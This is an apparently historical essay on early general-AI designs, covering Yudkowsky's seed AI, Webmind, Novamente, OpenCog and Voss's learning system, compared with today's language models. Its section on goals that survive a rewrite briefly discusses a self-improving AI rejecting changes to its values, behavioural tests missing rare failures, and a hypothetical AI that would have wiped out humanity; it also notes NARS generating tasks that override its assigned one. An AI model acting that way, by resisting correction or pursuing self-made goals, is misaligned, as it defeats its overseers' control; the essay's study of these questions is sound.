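De Garis could accept circuits that nobody understood, because he left their improvement to a genetic algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an AI to improve itself by studying its own program and working out a better one, which seemed to require a program it could read. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a seed AI that would redesign itself to become smarter, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, repeating this until it surpassed people.

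The statistician I. J. Good had predicted in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky tried to work out what internal design such a machine would need at the start. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology weapons might destroy humanity first. He aimed to have a working seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He originally hoped volunteers and a new industry would write most of it, but after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he planned to use a private research team.

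### From "domdules" to five layers

The 1998 version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" describes an AI made mainly of "domdules", or domain modules. Each dealt with something very general, such as causality or similarity, and contained small pieces of code rather than a store of facts. Yudkowsky attributed 80% of the challenge to the core architecture that connected them. He agreed with a critic that joining a program that reads printed letters to one that draws machine parts would not produce a mind unless the two shared symbols and could contribute to the same mental picture.

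By 2002, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky had reorganized the design into five layers, each depending on the one below.

| Layer | What it does | Who or what creates it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs the instructions | Programmers | The program itself |
| Sensory modalities | Detect features such as edges and shapes, and can also produce them as mental images | Programmers | An image of a glass object |
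| Concepts | Recognize a kind of thing, or change an image to fit it | The AI, from experience | "Light bulb", "triangular" |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts for the moment | The AI | "Triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan or design | The AI | Working out how to make one |

Yudkowsky thought programmers could write the senses by hand without making the system "crystalline and fragile", because even in people the senses are largely built in. His example was the part of the brain that handles vision, which can detect edges and motion from birth but has to learn what a butterfly is. The AI would not need human senses. For its early life in a simulated world, he suggested a sense for billiard balls, a large Go board, or computer code.

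Yudkowsky thought a programmer might have to supply a few concepts to get the AI started, but that the AI should replace them with its own as soon as possible. The AI might be unable to modify a concept it had not made itself, and it would lack the related ideas it would have picked up while learning that concept.

### A light bulb and a Lisp token

A classical program might represent a light bulb by the token `light-bulb` in Lisp, with links to other tokens such as `glass` and `fragile`. To show what this leaves out, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He described his own attempt roughly like this:

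1. "Triangular" applied to the bulb's shape, rather than to its colour or the thickness of its outline.
2. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so the two conflicted. The triangle became a pyramid.
3. A glass pyramid has sharp edges, which could cut someone.
4. The edges became rounded, and the image settled.

The whole process took less than a second. Yudkowsky offered it as an illustration rather than as evidence, because people are unreliable observers of their own thinking.

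A program that has only the tokens can link `triangular` to `light-bulb`, but it can't detect any conflict, because neither token contains a shape. Its programmers could add rules about solid objects and broken glass so that it could work out that a glass pyramid might cut someone, but they would have to think of the relevant rules in advance. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a visual sense could read many such facts off a mental image. If it pictures one runner overtaking another, it can see which is now closer to the finishing line without a rule about overtaking.

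Yudkowsky compared classical AI to a team trying to teach a computer to add without ever having heard of binary digits. A processor adds two 32-digit binary numbers by applying the same few rules at every position. The team instead enters each sum as a separate fact, such as 21 + 16 = 37. Each number has 2^32 possible values, so the table needs 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion, and the team concludes that addition requires a vast amount of common sense.

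Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that classical AI's problems had this cause. It is particularly unfair to Cyc, whose developers replaced millions of separate statements with general rules. But those rules still related tokens to other tokens, and Cyc had no image from which to read a fact that nobody had entered.

Yudkowsky wanted each concept to contain a "kernel", a pattern that could both recognize examples and change images. The kernel for "triangular" would let the AI tell whether an object was triangular and imagine a triangular version of something round. The AI also had to be able to learn the kernel from experience with a practical amount of computing. He expected the difficulties of these three requirements to multiply rather than add up. The paper set out the requirements for the kernel, the design's most important component, but did not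 supply one that met them.

### A sense for code

People have no sense for perceiving code, so they read a program line by line, work out what each line should do, and soon lose track of how the lines fit together. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter. He wanted to give the seed AI a "codic cortex", which would perceive code much as the visual cortex perceives a scene.

Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *What is a codic cortex?* that the codic cortex would notice small features of code, then larger features made up of them, and leave the AI's higher layers to think about their use. It would not write programs or decide what they were for. One method he suggested was to run each line on perhaps 100 typical inputs and 1,000 random ones. Suppose a line calculates an average by dividing a total by a count. If the count is never 0 in the typical runs but is 0 in 12 of the random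 ones, the AI would perceive a line that usually works but has a weak spot.

A sense also has to recognize the same thing in different conditions. A chess pawn still looks like the same pawn when somebody tilts it, although the image on the retina has changed. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky asked what features would let an AI see two versions of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, as "the same piece of code". They could look like this:

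```
fib(n):                          fib(n):
  if n < 2, return n               a = 0, b = 1
  return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)       repeat n times:
                                     a, b = b, a + b
                                   return a
```

Both versions give 13 when n is 7. But when n is 30, the version on the left makes about 2.7 million calls to itself, while the one on the right runs its loop 30 times. An AI that recognized them as equivalent could replace the slow one wherever it appeared in its own code.

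Sample runs cannot guarantee that two programs are equivalent, because the programs might agree on 1,100 inputs and differ on the next. Yudkowsky did not expect a guarantee. Human vision works on ordinary scenes but is useless on random dots, and he thought a codic cortex that handled every possible program equally well would probably be detecting the wrong features.

### The case for readable parts

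In September 1998, Joe Jenkins, a member of the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, asked whether Yudkowsky meant to evolve a mind with genetic algorithms. Yudkowsky said no. Someone had to work out what the brain does and deliberately program it into a computer. An evolved mind would be no easier to untangle than a brain, and neural networks should be used only "as a last resort". Together with the passages that Fehlinger copied from version 2.2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI", this gives the following argument:

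1. The practical way to build a very intelligent AI is to build a modest one that can improve itself.
2. To redesign one of its parts deliberately, the AI has to understand what the part does.
3. Trained networks are "very hard to understand, or debug, or sensibly modify".
4. A designer should therefore build the AI from parts it can understand, and use networks only when nothing else will work.

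The word "deliberately" matters in the second step because evolution improved brains without understanding them. Yudkowsky wanted something better because evolution can't plan ahead. Suppose an eye needs five new parts, each useless without the others, and the gene for each part is present in 20% of a population. If the genes are independent, only 1 animal in 3,125 has all five. Evolution therefore has to work through changes that are each useful on their own, whereas a designer can add all five parts at once. Yudkowsky still expected a young seed AI to make some blind changes, as EURISKO did, until it was intelligent enough to do better.

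The third step was true of large networks in 1998 and is still largely true, but training can improve a network without anyone understanding the result. By 2002 Yudkowsky had pointed out that flipping a random bit in a program does much more damage than a similar change to a neural network, which makes networks easier to train. If training could replace most of the redesign, the AI would not need to understand each part, and the argument's second step would fail.

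Yudkowsky also distrusted neural networks because he had observed that people who solve a problem tend to express the solution as code. When someone proposed using a network, he suspected that they did not really understand the problem. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for a programmer whose problem can be understood well enough to program, but it is less helpful for recognizing faces, which people do easily without being able to explain how.

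### Mindstuff and the Law of Pragmatism

Yudkowsky acknowledged that making everything readable would also harm the AI when he warned about "fragile, crystalline, simplistic code". In an ordinary program, each step in a long chain depends on others, so a single mistake can break the chain. An AI built this way would break itself with most of its experiments, as EURISKO tended to do when Lenat's heuristics were still a page long.

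Yudkowsky's answer was "mindstuff", the material from which the AI would make its concepts and which "both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate". Mindstuff would fill the AI's architecture as liquid fills pipes. To make it tolerate errors, he suggested concepts that averaged many small answers. The AI could then change a concept without breaking it, and keep the changes that helped.

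For example, suppose a program recognizes a billiard ball only if it passes all ten tests. If a change breaks one test so that it always fails, the program never recognizes a ball again. Suppose instead that the program uses 100 small tests and accepts anything that passes more than 60. If a real ball normally passes 80, it will still pass at least 75 after a change breaks five tests, which is enough to be recognized.

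But the second program is harder to understand. Each test is easy to read, but explaining why the program rejected a particular ball requires considering how all 100 tests add up. A connectionist unit adds up evidence in much the same way. If each test is itself the average of 100 smaller ones, and each of those is the average of 100 more, there are a million tests at the lowest level, and the program is about as hard to follow as a network. Mindstuff had to be rich enough to survive changes but simple enough to read. Yudkowsky described this ideal without showing how to achieve it.

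In one passage, Yudkowsky told designers to sit down and write the code for a mental ability. Fehlinger noticed the difficulty and commented that some might say code a person can sit down and write is already too high-level to be mindstuff.

Yudkowsky's "Law of Pragmatism" made the problem harder. According to this law, any form of cognition that someone can formalize mathematically or implement in a provably correct way is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He was attacking the habit of explaining an impressive thought with a very short program. For example, a person's reasoning may look like a syllogism when written down, but they may have reached the conclusion by picturing the situation and looking at the result.

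The law has held up well as a warning about short logical procedures, but it is harder to defend as a general rule, because a page of mathematics can specify how to train a modern network. A defender could answer that the law concerns the thinking itself, not the method that produces it, and that nobody has a short formal description of what a large trained network does. But read that way, the law supports using networks, because training can produce complexity that nobody could write down. Yudkowsky drew the opposite practical conclusion, that people would have to do a great deal of work to program the complexity.

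### Charpentier's case for networks

Emmanuel Charpentier defended networks on the same mailing list in September 1998. Simple artificial networks were already good at some tasks, so he expected memory, analogy, imagination and intuition to emerge as people added more layers and connections. Networks could hold conflicting beliefs, as people do. He also expected the first AI to share most human strengths and weaknesses, so it would have no overwhelming advantage.

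Yudkowsky replied that flatworm brains are neural networks too, so human intelligence must depend on more powerful principles. Abilities such as memory and abstract thought would "not appear unless we summon them". He cited Copycat, which breaks analogy down into bonds, groups and descriptions, as an example of how to program such an ability. He added that any system more sophisticated than simple logic could hold conflicting beliefs.

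He also rejected the prediction that an AI would share human weaknesses. Neurons perform huge numbers of operations without getting bored, but people cannot order their own neurons to multiply two 20-digit numbers. An AI could pass such work to a fast, exact procedure, much as Charpentier might use a pocket calculator, though its higher-level thinking would still make mistakes.

Large language models have since learned to draw analogies and do much else that nobody programmed into them, as Charpentier expected. Like people, they have also tended to make mistakes in long multiplication. But a language model can write and run a short program to do the multiplication, so a system whose higher-level thinking takes place in a neural network can still have the advantage Yudkowsky described.

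### Gingell's charge that the design was classical

Matt Gingell wrote in 1999, after skimming the design, that it did not differ significantly from classical AI. He saw a traditional plan, with modules of specialized knowledge arranged around a central model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the modules contained code for general abilities, not knowledge about cars or the French Revolution. He said "world-model" was just a term for the contents of all the modules together, not a central component.

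This answers the charge that the design was an expert system under another name. Gingell's other, more serious objection was that anyone who had written a program that could understand and improve itself in an open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. "Precisely," Yudkowsky replied, and called this the entire problem of seed AI.

Self-improvement was attractive because people would not have to write a fully intelligent program, but this reply concedes that they would still have to write one intelligent enough to do AI research on itself. Lenat's knowledge pump depended on a similar threshold, which Cyc never reached. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that the belief in a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century. Those failures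 did not show where the threshold was or prove that it was out of reach.

### Fehlinger's charge about motive

In April 2001, Fehlinger tried to explain why the design seemed to lean in two directions. He thought Yudkowsky had realized that classical AI was in trouble but felt he had to cling to part of it. Without source code that its codic cortex could examine, the AI couldn't improve itself, and it had to improve itself to bring about the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Yudkowsky saw as the salvation of the human race. Yudkowsky had written about what a researcher might do with access to their own "neural source code", and Fehlinger asked what would happen if no such code existed.

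Yudkowsky replied with "a resounding 'No'" to the question of whether the design was symbolic or connectionist, meaning that it was neither. He argued that a classical program had something like the structure of a thought, but with Lisp tokens in place of concepts. To think of a green hot dog, a mind had to use the concept "green" to change an image of a hot dog.

This did not answer the charge about motive, so Fehlinger repeated it two days later, telling Yudkowsky to guard against a "burning desire" for something to power a runaway Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that because he cared about the outcome, he had no reason to be attached to a particular theory of how to reach it, and that he would add another layer to the design if it turned out to need one. He complained that both camps suffered from the "Physicist's Paradigm", the belief that one major trick must be the whole answer.

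Yudkowsky's reply justifies his willingness to revise the layers. But Fehlinger had asked about the assumption, shared by all the versions, that the AI would improve itself by understanding its own code. Adding a layer would not change that assumption. Fehlinger's account of the motive doesn't show that the assumption was false, since something can be true even when people strongly want it to be.

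Fehlinger forecast that AI might move away from digital computers altogether, but today's large networks still run on digital hardware. They have source code in the ordinary sense, but most of what they have learned is in their weights.

Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the discussion, built neural models of memory. Yudkowsky had argued that a Hopfield network, which settles into whichever stored pattern best fits its input, lacked the structure to picture a triangular light bulb. Sandberg agreed that a single Hopfield network was rather limited, but thought several connected ones might manage it, although combining the features correctly would be complicated. In 2021 OpenAI's DALL-E, a neural network that makes pictures from descriptions, produced armchairs in the shape of an avocado. It had learned from captioned pictures how to give one thing the shape of another, without a hand-written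 visual sense.

### Goals that survive a rewrite

An AI that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite its goals. Lenat had protected a small core of EURISKO from the rest of the program, but Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to eventually replace its original code with its own machine code. He did not want to rely on fixed prohibitions like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, and the 1998 contents page lists a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document from June 2001, describes the design features and mental architecture that he thought would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly".

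In the design outlined in the 2002 paper, a "supergoal" describes what the AI values for its own sake. Anything else has value only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to the supergoal. Human goals are less orderly. People evolved a sex drive because it led to reproduction, but the drive persists when they use contraception. In Yudkowsky's AI, a subgoal would lose its value as soon as the AI saw that the subgoal would no longer lead to the supergoal.

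Self-improvement can be a subgoal of this kind, in which case the AI has a reason to reject a change that would make it smarter but alter what it values. Suppose it values one outcome at 100 and has a 50% chance of achieving it, so its expected value is 50. A proposed rewrite would raise the chance to 80%, but has a probability *q* of changing the supergoal, in which case the new version would not pursue the outcome at all. The rewrite is worth making only if

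100 × 0.8 × (1 − *q*) > 50,

which means that *q* must be below 37.5%. People who had to live with the result would want a far lower limit. Either way, the decision depends on a good estimate of *q*.

Readable parts would help with the estimate, because the AI and its programmers could compare the old and new versions and trace what each change affected. If the goals were spread over trained weights, the AI and its programmers would have to rely mainly on behavioural tests, which are poor at detecting rare failures. Passing 300 independent tests, for example, is still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level.

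A proof would be better than either method, but under the Law of Pragmatism, provably correct cognition was too simple to matter, so a goal system that mattered could not have a proof. Yudkowsky also didn't want the AI to preserve a particular description of morality forever. In his 2002 paper, he suggested that a mind could treat its current description as an uncertain approximation and keep reasoning about what it approximated. The AI would then have to preserve its intention to get morality right while changing its mind about what that required, which is harder to check than whether a line of code has stayed the same.

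Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* (short for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a later name for the design) that the structure needed for Friendliness had to be complete by the time the AI either moved into its own machine code or became significantly creative in modelling itself. From then on, people would be teaching the AI more than programming it. Readable code was therefore most useful to people at the start, and the AI might later rewrite itself in a form only it could follow.

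The early milestones were much more modest. The programmers would first get all the parts to produce one thought they had chosen in advance. They would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and see whether the AI could form it again in a simulated world where the symbol was useful. Yudkowsky guessed the AI might be able to learn tic-tac-toe at about this stage. The Singularity Institute never built the seed AI, so nobody found out whether mindstuff could work.

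### AI research without readable weights

AI systems now help improve AI without reading their own weights. Much like human researchers, they write code, test it and build on what works.

In 2025, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. The calculation became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. None of this required interpreting the Gemini models' weights.

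The second step of Yudkowsky's argument holds for what these systems redesign deliberately. A model has to understand a training program to improve it, and it can, because the program is ordinary code. But gradient descent then sets the next model's weights, and nobody has to understand them for that model to be better. Yudkowsky was right that self-improvement needed readable code, but the code could be in the programs that produce and test the mind rather than in the mind itself.

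Yudkowsky was also right that AI would be good at programming. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called source code the natural domain of AI and proposed that AI's first commercial use should be to help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Language models became useful for this early on, but they learned to recognize patterns in code by training on an enormous number of programs that people had written, rather than through a codic cortex.

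Current systems don't meet the definition in LessWrong's *Seed AI*, which describes a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. People still choose AlphaEvolve's problems and write its tests, and a major improvement to a model may require a long and expensive training run. A seed AI could in principle change one part of itself and test the result immediately, so someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could argue that a readable mind would improve faster. Nobody has built a seed AI to test this. But AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training makes it hard to argue that opaque weights prevent an AI from contributing to its own improvement.

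When a model helps to train its successor, the model and its developers still cannot read the new weights well enough to confirm what the successor values. They rely heavily on tests of its behaviour, which can miss rare failures.

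## Webmind and other hybrid designs

Yudkowsky rejected both symbolic AI and connectionism, while Ben Goertzel tried to combine them. Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, co-founded a company in 1997 to build and sell a thinking machine. The company, later named Webmind Inc., made the period's main attempt at a hybrid design, one that combines explicit symbols or rules with learned, network-like processes.

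Goertzel thought of a mind as a network of small programs, or "actors", that recognize patterns in one another and create new actors from what they find. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalled that a first version from 1994 did little except use up the computer's memory.

### The case for one shared network

Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, in *Digital Intuition*, the design book they wrote for Webmind in early 2001, give an argument that goes roughly like this:

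1. A simple, uniform network of actors could think in principle, but it would be far too slow on any available computer.
2. A practical mind therefore needs specialized methods for language, reasoning, numerical data and so on, just as the brain has specialized regions.
3. Specialized programs that store knowledge in different forms cannot build on one another's results.
4. So all the methods should work on a single network of nodes and links.

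Minsky had also wanted a mind to use many methods, but he expected it to need many representations as well. Goertzel thought most earlier projects worked on one part of a mind in isolation. He found a place in Webmind for Soar's division of goals into subgoals, and thought the CAM-Brain Machine might serve as a component.

The first step is the most open to doubt. Goertzel believed that even formal logic could emerge from simple neural processes given a very long time, but he had his team program it by hand as a shortcut. Neural networks have since learned to reason without hand-written rules of logic, though on far more powerful computers than he had.

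### Logical links that also carry attention

A node in Webmind could stand for a word, a concept, a document or an action, and a link stood for a relation. The basic logical relation was inheritance. "Cat" inherits from "animal" to the extent that, if something is a cat, one can infer that it is an animal. Links typically had a truth value made up of two numbers: a strength, between 0 and 1, and a confidence, which indicated how reliable the strength was. If the program had data on ten birds, nine of which could fly, the link from "bird" to "flying thing" might have a strength of 0.9 but a low confidence. With data on 10,000 birds, 9,000 of which could fly, the strength would still be 0.9 but the confidence would be high.

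Much of the logic came from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who had spent years developing a system called NARS for reasoning with uncertain knowledge.

The same links carried activation, as connections do in a neural network. Nodes that had recently received a lot of activation got more computing time. A node could also send out packets of activation, called stimuli, and the nodes they reached formed its "halo" of associated nodes.

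Goertzel and colleagues give the example of inferring that birds can fall, because birds fly and flying things can fall. The company kept its formulas secret, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Flying thing | 0.90 |
| Bird | Egg | 0.45 |
| Bird | Worm | 0.15 |
| Flying thing | Thing that can fall | 0.80 |
| Flying thing | Wing | 0.40 |
| Egg | Shell | 0.60 |
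| Egg | Breakfast | 0.30 |

The links from "bird" to "flying thing" and from "flying thing" to "thing that can fall" are logical, and each has a confidence of 0.9. The other links are loose associations.

1. **Attention spreads.** "Bird" sends out 100 stimuli, which divide in proportion to the strengths of its links. "Flying thing" gets 60, "egg" gets 30 and "worm" gets 10.
2. **It spreads again.** Of the 60 stimuli at "flying thing", 40 move on to "thing that can fall" and 20 to "wing". The 30 at "egg" also divide, and the 10 at "worm" stay there.
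3. **The halo guides the reasoning.** Suppose the program looks for a logical relation between "bird" and any node that has received at least 35% of the stimuli. Two nodes qualify, "flying thing" with 60 and "thing that can fall" with 40. "Bird" already has a logical link to "flying thing", so the program looks for one to "thing that can fall".
4. **The program makes an inference.** It combines the two logical links by multiplying their values. The result is a new link from "bird" to "thing that can fall", with a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
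5. **The new link redirects attention.** The next time "bird" sends out 100 stimuli, about 32 of them go straight to "thing that can fall".

Multiplication makes the strength too low here, because penguins can fall too. A better formula would add an estimate for birds that don't fly.

A network of a million nodes has about a trillion ordered pairs, far too many for a program to check each one for a logical relation. Goertzel and Wang hoped that halos would lead the program to the few pairs worth checking. Cyc's developers had faced this problem as their assertions accumulated.

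### What the team built

About 45 people worked on the AI Engine, about 30 of them in Brazil, and at one point the whole company employed 130 people. In early 2001 the team completed version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java and could hold millions of nodes and billions of links. The design had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link.

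Version 0.5 was best at finding relations between words and concepts. It could export these as rules that simpler programs used to index documents, rather like an elaborate thesaurus. It could not hold a conversation in English. The team had tried to teach it language from texts alone, but this worked poorly, so they added grammatical rules from linguists' databases. They also designed "Baby Webmind", which would learn what words meant by acting in a simulated world of files and folders. For example, it might understand moving house by analogy with moving a file. Baby Webmind did not work yet in April 2001.

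The company's products made little use of the hybrid design. One predicted financial markets from news and prices, and another sorted documents into categories. For both, the team found that simpler methods, combined with pieces of the AI Engine, worked well enough and were easier to manage. Goertzel put the document sorter's accuracy at 98%, against 40% to 60% for its competitors. This comparison, even if fair, is not evidence for the AI Engine, because the product did not run on it.

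### Too slow to teach and too complex to tune

Goertzel estimated that version 0.5 was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of numerical parameters, which controlled things such as how speculative its inferences were and how activation spread. A good value for one parameter could depend on the values of many others.

The slowness made the tuning much harder. Suppose there are 200 parameters, which form 19,900 pairs. Measuring the effect of each parameter and each pair would take at least 20,100 test runs. At an hour per run, that is more than two years, without testing combinations of three or more. If the program were 100 times faster, the same runs would take just over a week. The team also had to debug the program while tuning it, so a bad result could come from a programming error or a badly chosen parameter value.

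Webmind combined logical rules, simulated evolution and spreading activation. Backpropagation can correct all the weights of a neural network at once, but no single method could trace an error back through all three of Webmind's components. The team planned to use evolution to choose Webmind's parameters, but this also required many test runs.

To fix this, the team decided to move most of the work out of the shared network. They had concluded that about 80% of mental processes did not need its full generality, so they assigned these to separate programs called MindServers, some of which stored knowledge in specialized forms. Only processes that had to interact constantly would stay in the shared network, which the team expected to be almost as hard to tune as before. The change was sensible engineering, but it undermined the argument that all the methods should work on a single network.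 One of the Brazilian engineers also rewrote the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, which ran much faster.

### How the company failed

Webmind Inc. was short of money almost from the start. Its first funding, in early 1998, was enough for a few months, and an article in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted wealthy readers as investors. The market predictor was nearly impossible to sell because so many frauds claimed to have one. By 2000 the company had a few customers for its document sorter, but then technology shares collapsed and potential buyers stopped spending. An overseas media company that had promised to invest withdrew after eight months of negotiations. Much of a replacement investment fell through after a scandal involving one of the investors. The company closed on 2 April 2001, and several dozen developers kept working without pay.

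Goertzel thought his company would have survived if the media company had invested, though he also blamed its own weak marketing and sales. The lack of money explains when the work stopped, but the program was already too slow to teach. More money would have paid for an attempt to fix this, but the attempt might have failed.

In March 2001, Goertzel estimated that the team had written 85% to 90% of the code for "real AI", and that a program capable of highly intelligent conversation was one to three years away. A later version, originally due in December 2003, was meant to understand and improve its own source code, as Yudkowsky wanted his seed AI to do. The percentage was a poor measure of progress because most of the remaining work was speeding up, tuning and teaching the program. Nobody could say how long that would take or whether the result would be intelligent.

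### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had managed Webmind's AI developers, started again with a system called Novamente. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection they edited, describe it as another combination of logic, evolution and other methods acting on shared knowledge, but warn that combining two good ideas can produce a bad one. They wrote Novamente mainly in C++, and moved further from the human brain as a model wherever another method ran faster. They had implemented only about a quarter of the design, but estimated the rest would take one or two years.

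The book helped establish artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a field. Wang's Temple University web page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the beginning of research devoted to AGI to this collection, which the editors began compiling in 2001.

Like Webmind, Novamente earned money from narrower uses. The company Biomind used the unfinished system to analyse genetic data. Goertzel (2021), in *Goertzel CV May 2021*, also lists PetBrain (software for controlling virtual pets in online games) and a team of 15 programmers and scientists.

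In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project that drew on Novamente's design and code. Its central store, the Atomspace, again contains nodes and links that can have truth values and attention values. SingularityNET, an organization that Goertzel leads, supports a redesign of this system called OpenCog Hyperon. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, which stores programs in the same network as other knowledge, so one program can inspect and rewrite another. Its developers released an alpha version in 2024 and want to connect it to large language models. Hyperon is a set of tools for building a general intelligence, but its developers have not yet built one. Today's leading general-purpose models are large neural networks that do not use Hyperon.

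### Voss's alternative: learning from the senses

Peter Voss, whose company Adaptive A.I. was building a prototype, thought designers should leave out hand-entered knowledge altogether. He argued in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, not having many of them already. A system that could learn would make most of the work of filling databases unnecessary and could keep its knowledge up to date.

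Voss's prototype also used nodes and links, but it formed its patterns from sensory data. It stored each pattern as a list of numbers with a tolerance. For example, suppose it has stored an object 10 cm wide and 10 cm high, with a tolerance of 2 cm. If it detects an object 11 cm by 10 cm, it adjusts the stored pattern slightly. An object 20 cm by 5 cm is too different, so the prototype stores a new pattern. Links recorded which patterns occurred together or in sequence, and activation spread along them to make related patterns easier to recognize.

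Voss planned three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds. The system would learn to spot abnormal events in a guarded building, to name at least 100 objects, and to find hidden rewards in a maze. Other programs had already done such things, but he wanted one system to learn all three tasks without being programmed for any of them.

In a section written with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, Voss criticized Novamente for relying on reasoning methods that its designers had written. These methods contained the designers' assumptions about meaning, which the system had not learned from experience. Voss and Legg expected this to cause the same problems as in classical AI, including brittleness.

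The criticism was partly justified. Goertzel himself had argued against Cyc that a mind can make intelligent use only of knowledge it has worked out for itself. Baby Webmind was his attempt to meet that requirement, yet his team also planned to enter common-sense knowledge by hand to speed up learning. Webmind was less open to the charge of brittleness than a system of strict rules, because new evidence could change the strength and confidence of any link, but its developers still had to write the rules that combined those links.

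Voss's own plan depended on starting with animal abilities and leaving language and logic until later. He expected these to grow out of the same basic mechanisms, because he thought the structural differences between people and higher animals were modest. Large language models instead became fluent mainly by training on text, without first learning animal abilities such as finding their way through a maze. Voss had listed the attempt to get meaningful conversation from "an isolated network of symbols" among the field's serious mistakes. He was right, however, that learning would prove a better source of general knowledge than entering it by hand.

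Voss placed his work on the connectionist side, but he wanted a readable system. He objected to evolved designs partly because they were opaque, and saw it as an advantage that engineers could label an artificial system's nodes and links. He called the choice between explicit symbols and incomprehensible patterns a "false dichotomy".

### Readable links and unpredictable behaviour

Goertzel and colleagues described Webmind as "transparent" because a person could look inside it and see how it did what it had learned to do. This was true of its individual links. In the example, anyone can read that birds fly with a strength of 0.9, and see which two premises led to the conclusion that birds can fall. The rules Webmind exported were readable too. But its developers admitted that it was sometimes hard to work out how the system did something.

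A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the program processes many recipes before it has made the inference about falling, and the link from "bird" to "egg" strengthens from 0.45 to 0.90. More stimuli now go to "egg", and only 31 of the 100 reach "thing that can fall", which is below the 35% threshold, so the program never tries the inference. Every link is still easy to read, and the links about flight have not changed. To find out why the program has not concluded that birds can fall, a person would have to look at its links about eggs. In a network with billions of links and hundreds of parameters, such influences could come from almost anywhere.

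The hybrid's individual parts were therefore still legible, but their combined behaviour was much less so. It also had drawbacks from both traditions, since people had to write a great deal of code and knowledge and then tune a complicated network. Goertzel expected it to learn and adapt more flexibly than a purely symbolic system, but version 0.5 was too slow to show whether it could.

Wang accepted that this kind of system would be unpredictable in practice. In a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, he explained that an observer could predict exactly how NARS would handle a task only by knowing its complete initial state and everything it had experienced since. NARS also creates new tasks to carry out the ones people give it. Because its knowledge can be wrong, some of these new tasks may not help with the original one, and they can become strong enough to stop NARS from carrying it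 out. Wang saw this as a source of creativity as well as a loss of control.

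## Whether powerful AI had to be unreadable

A person could read any single link in Webmind, even if nobody could predict what billions of them would do together. In a large language model, nobody can interpret most of the individual weights. Yet these models are now the strongest AI systems, which settles one argument of the 1990s by showing that an AI can become very capable without anyone, including the AI itself, being able to read how it thinks.

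The success of large neural networks doesn't settle whether a capable AI had to be unreadable. Nobody has built a legible system that comes close to a large language model in capability. This could mean that no such system is possible, or only that one is harder to build and training a network worked first. Much of the argument has been with Yudkowsky, who both before and after large networks succeeded wanted AI that people could understand, though his reasons changed.

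### Yudkowsky's turn to mathematics

In 2002 Yudkowsky still held to his Law of Pragmatism, under which any thinking that could be formalized was too simple to matter. A few years later he was looking for a mathematical theory of minds. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes part of the change. When he put his five-layer design online, Emil Gilliam remarked that it closely resembled Yudkowsky's account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it. He later dismissed this as an excuse. People who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers, but understanding it would let them build one in almost any shape.

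The new idea came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a certain outcome without thinking or evolving. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third example led him to ask what all three had in common. He answered that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process. A mind of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a utility function that scores the outcomes.

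Suppose the model predicts that one plan will produce ten factories and no forests, and another two factories and five forests. An AI whose utility function counts factories picks the first plan, and one whose utility function counts forests picks the second. Both use the same model, so a highly intelligent AI could pursue any goal. Yudkowsky now saw that an AI with his own 1997 goal system would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

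A reader called Roko objected that not every mind maximizes a utility function, and that a formula's simplicity is no reason to build an AI around it. Yudkowsky agreed that people don't maximize one, but still thought the insight was sound. Roko's objection matters more now because the large networks that succeeded have no explicit utility function.

Yudkowsky had also thought of probability theory as a useful tool, until he read a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that presented it as a set of laws. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the difference with a puzzle. A mathematician says, "I have two children, and at least one of them is a boy." How likely is it that both are boys?

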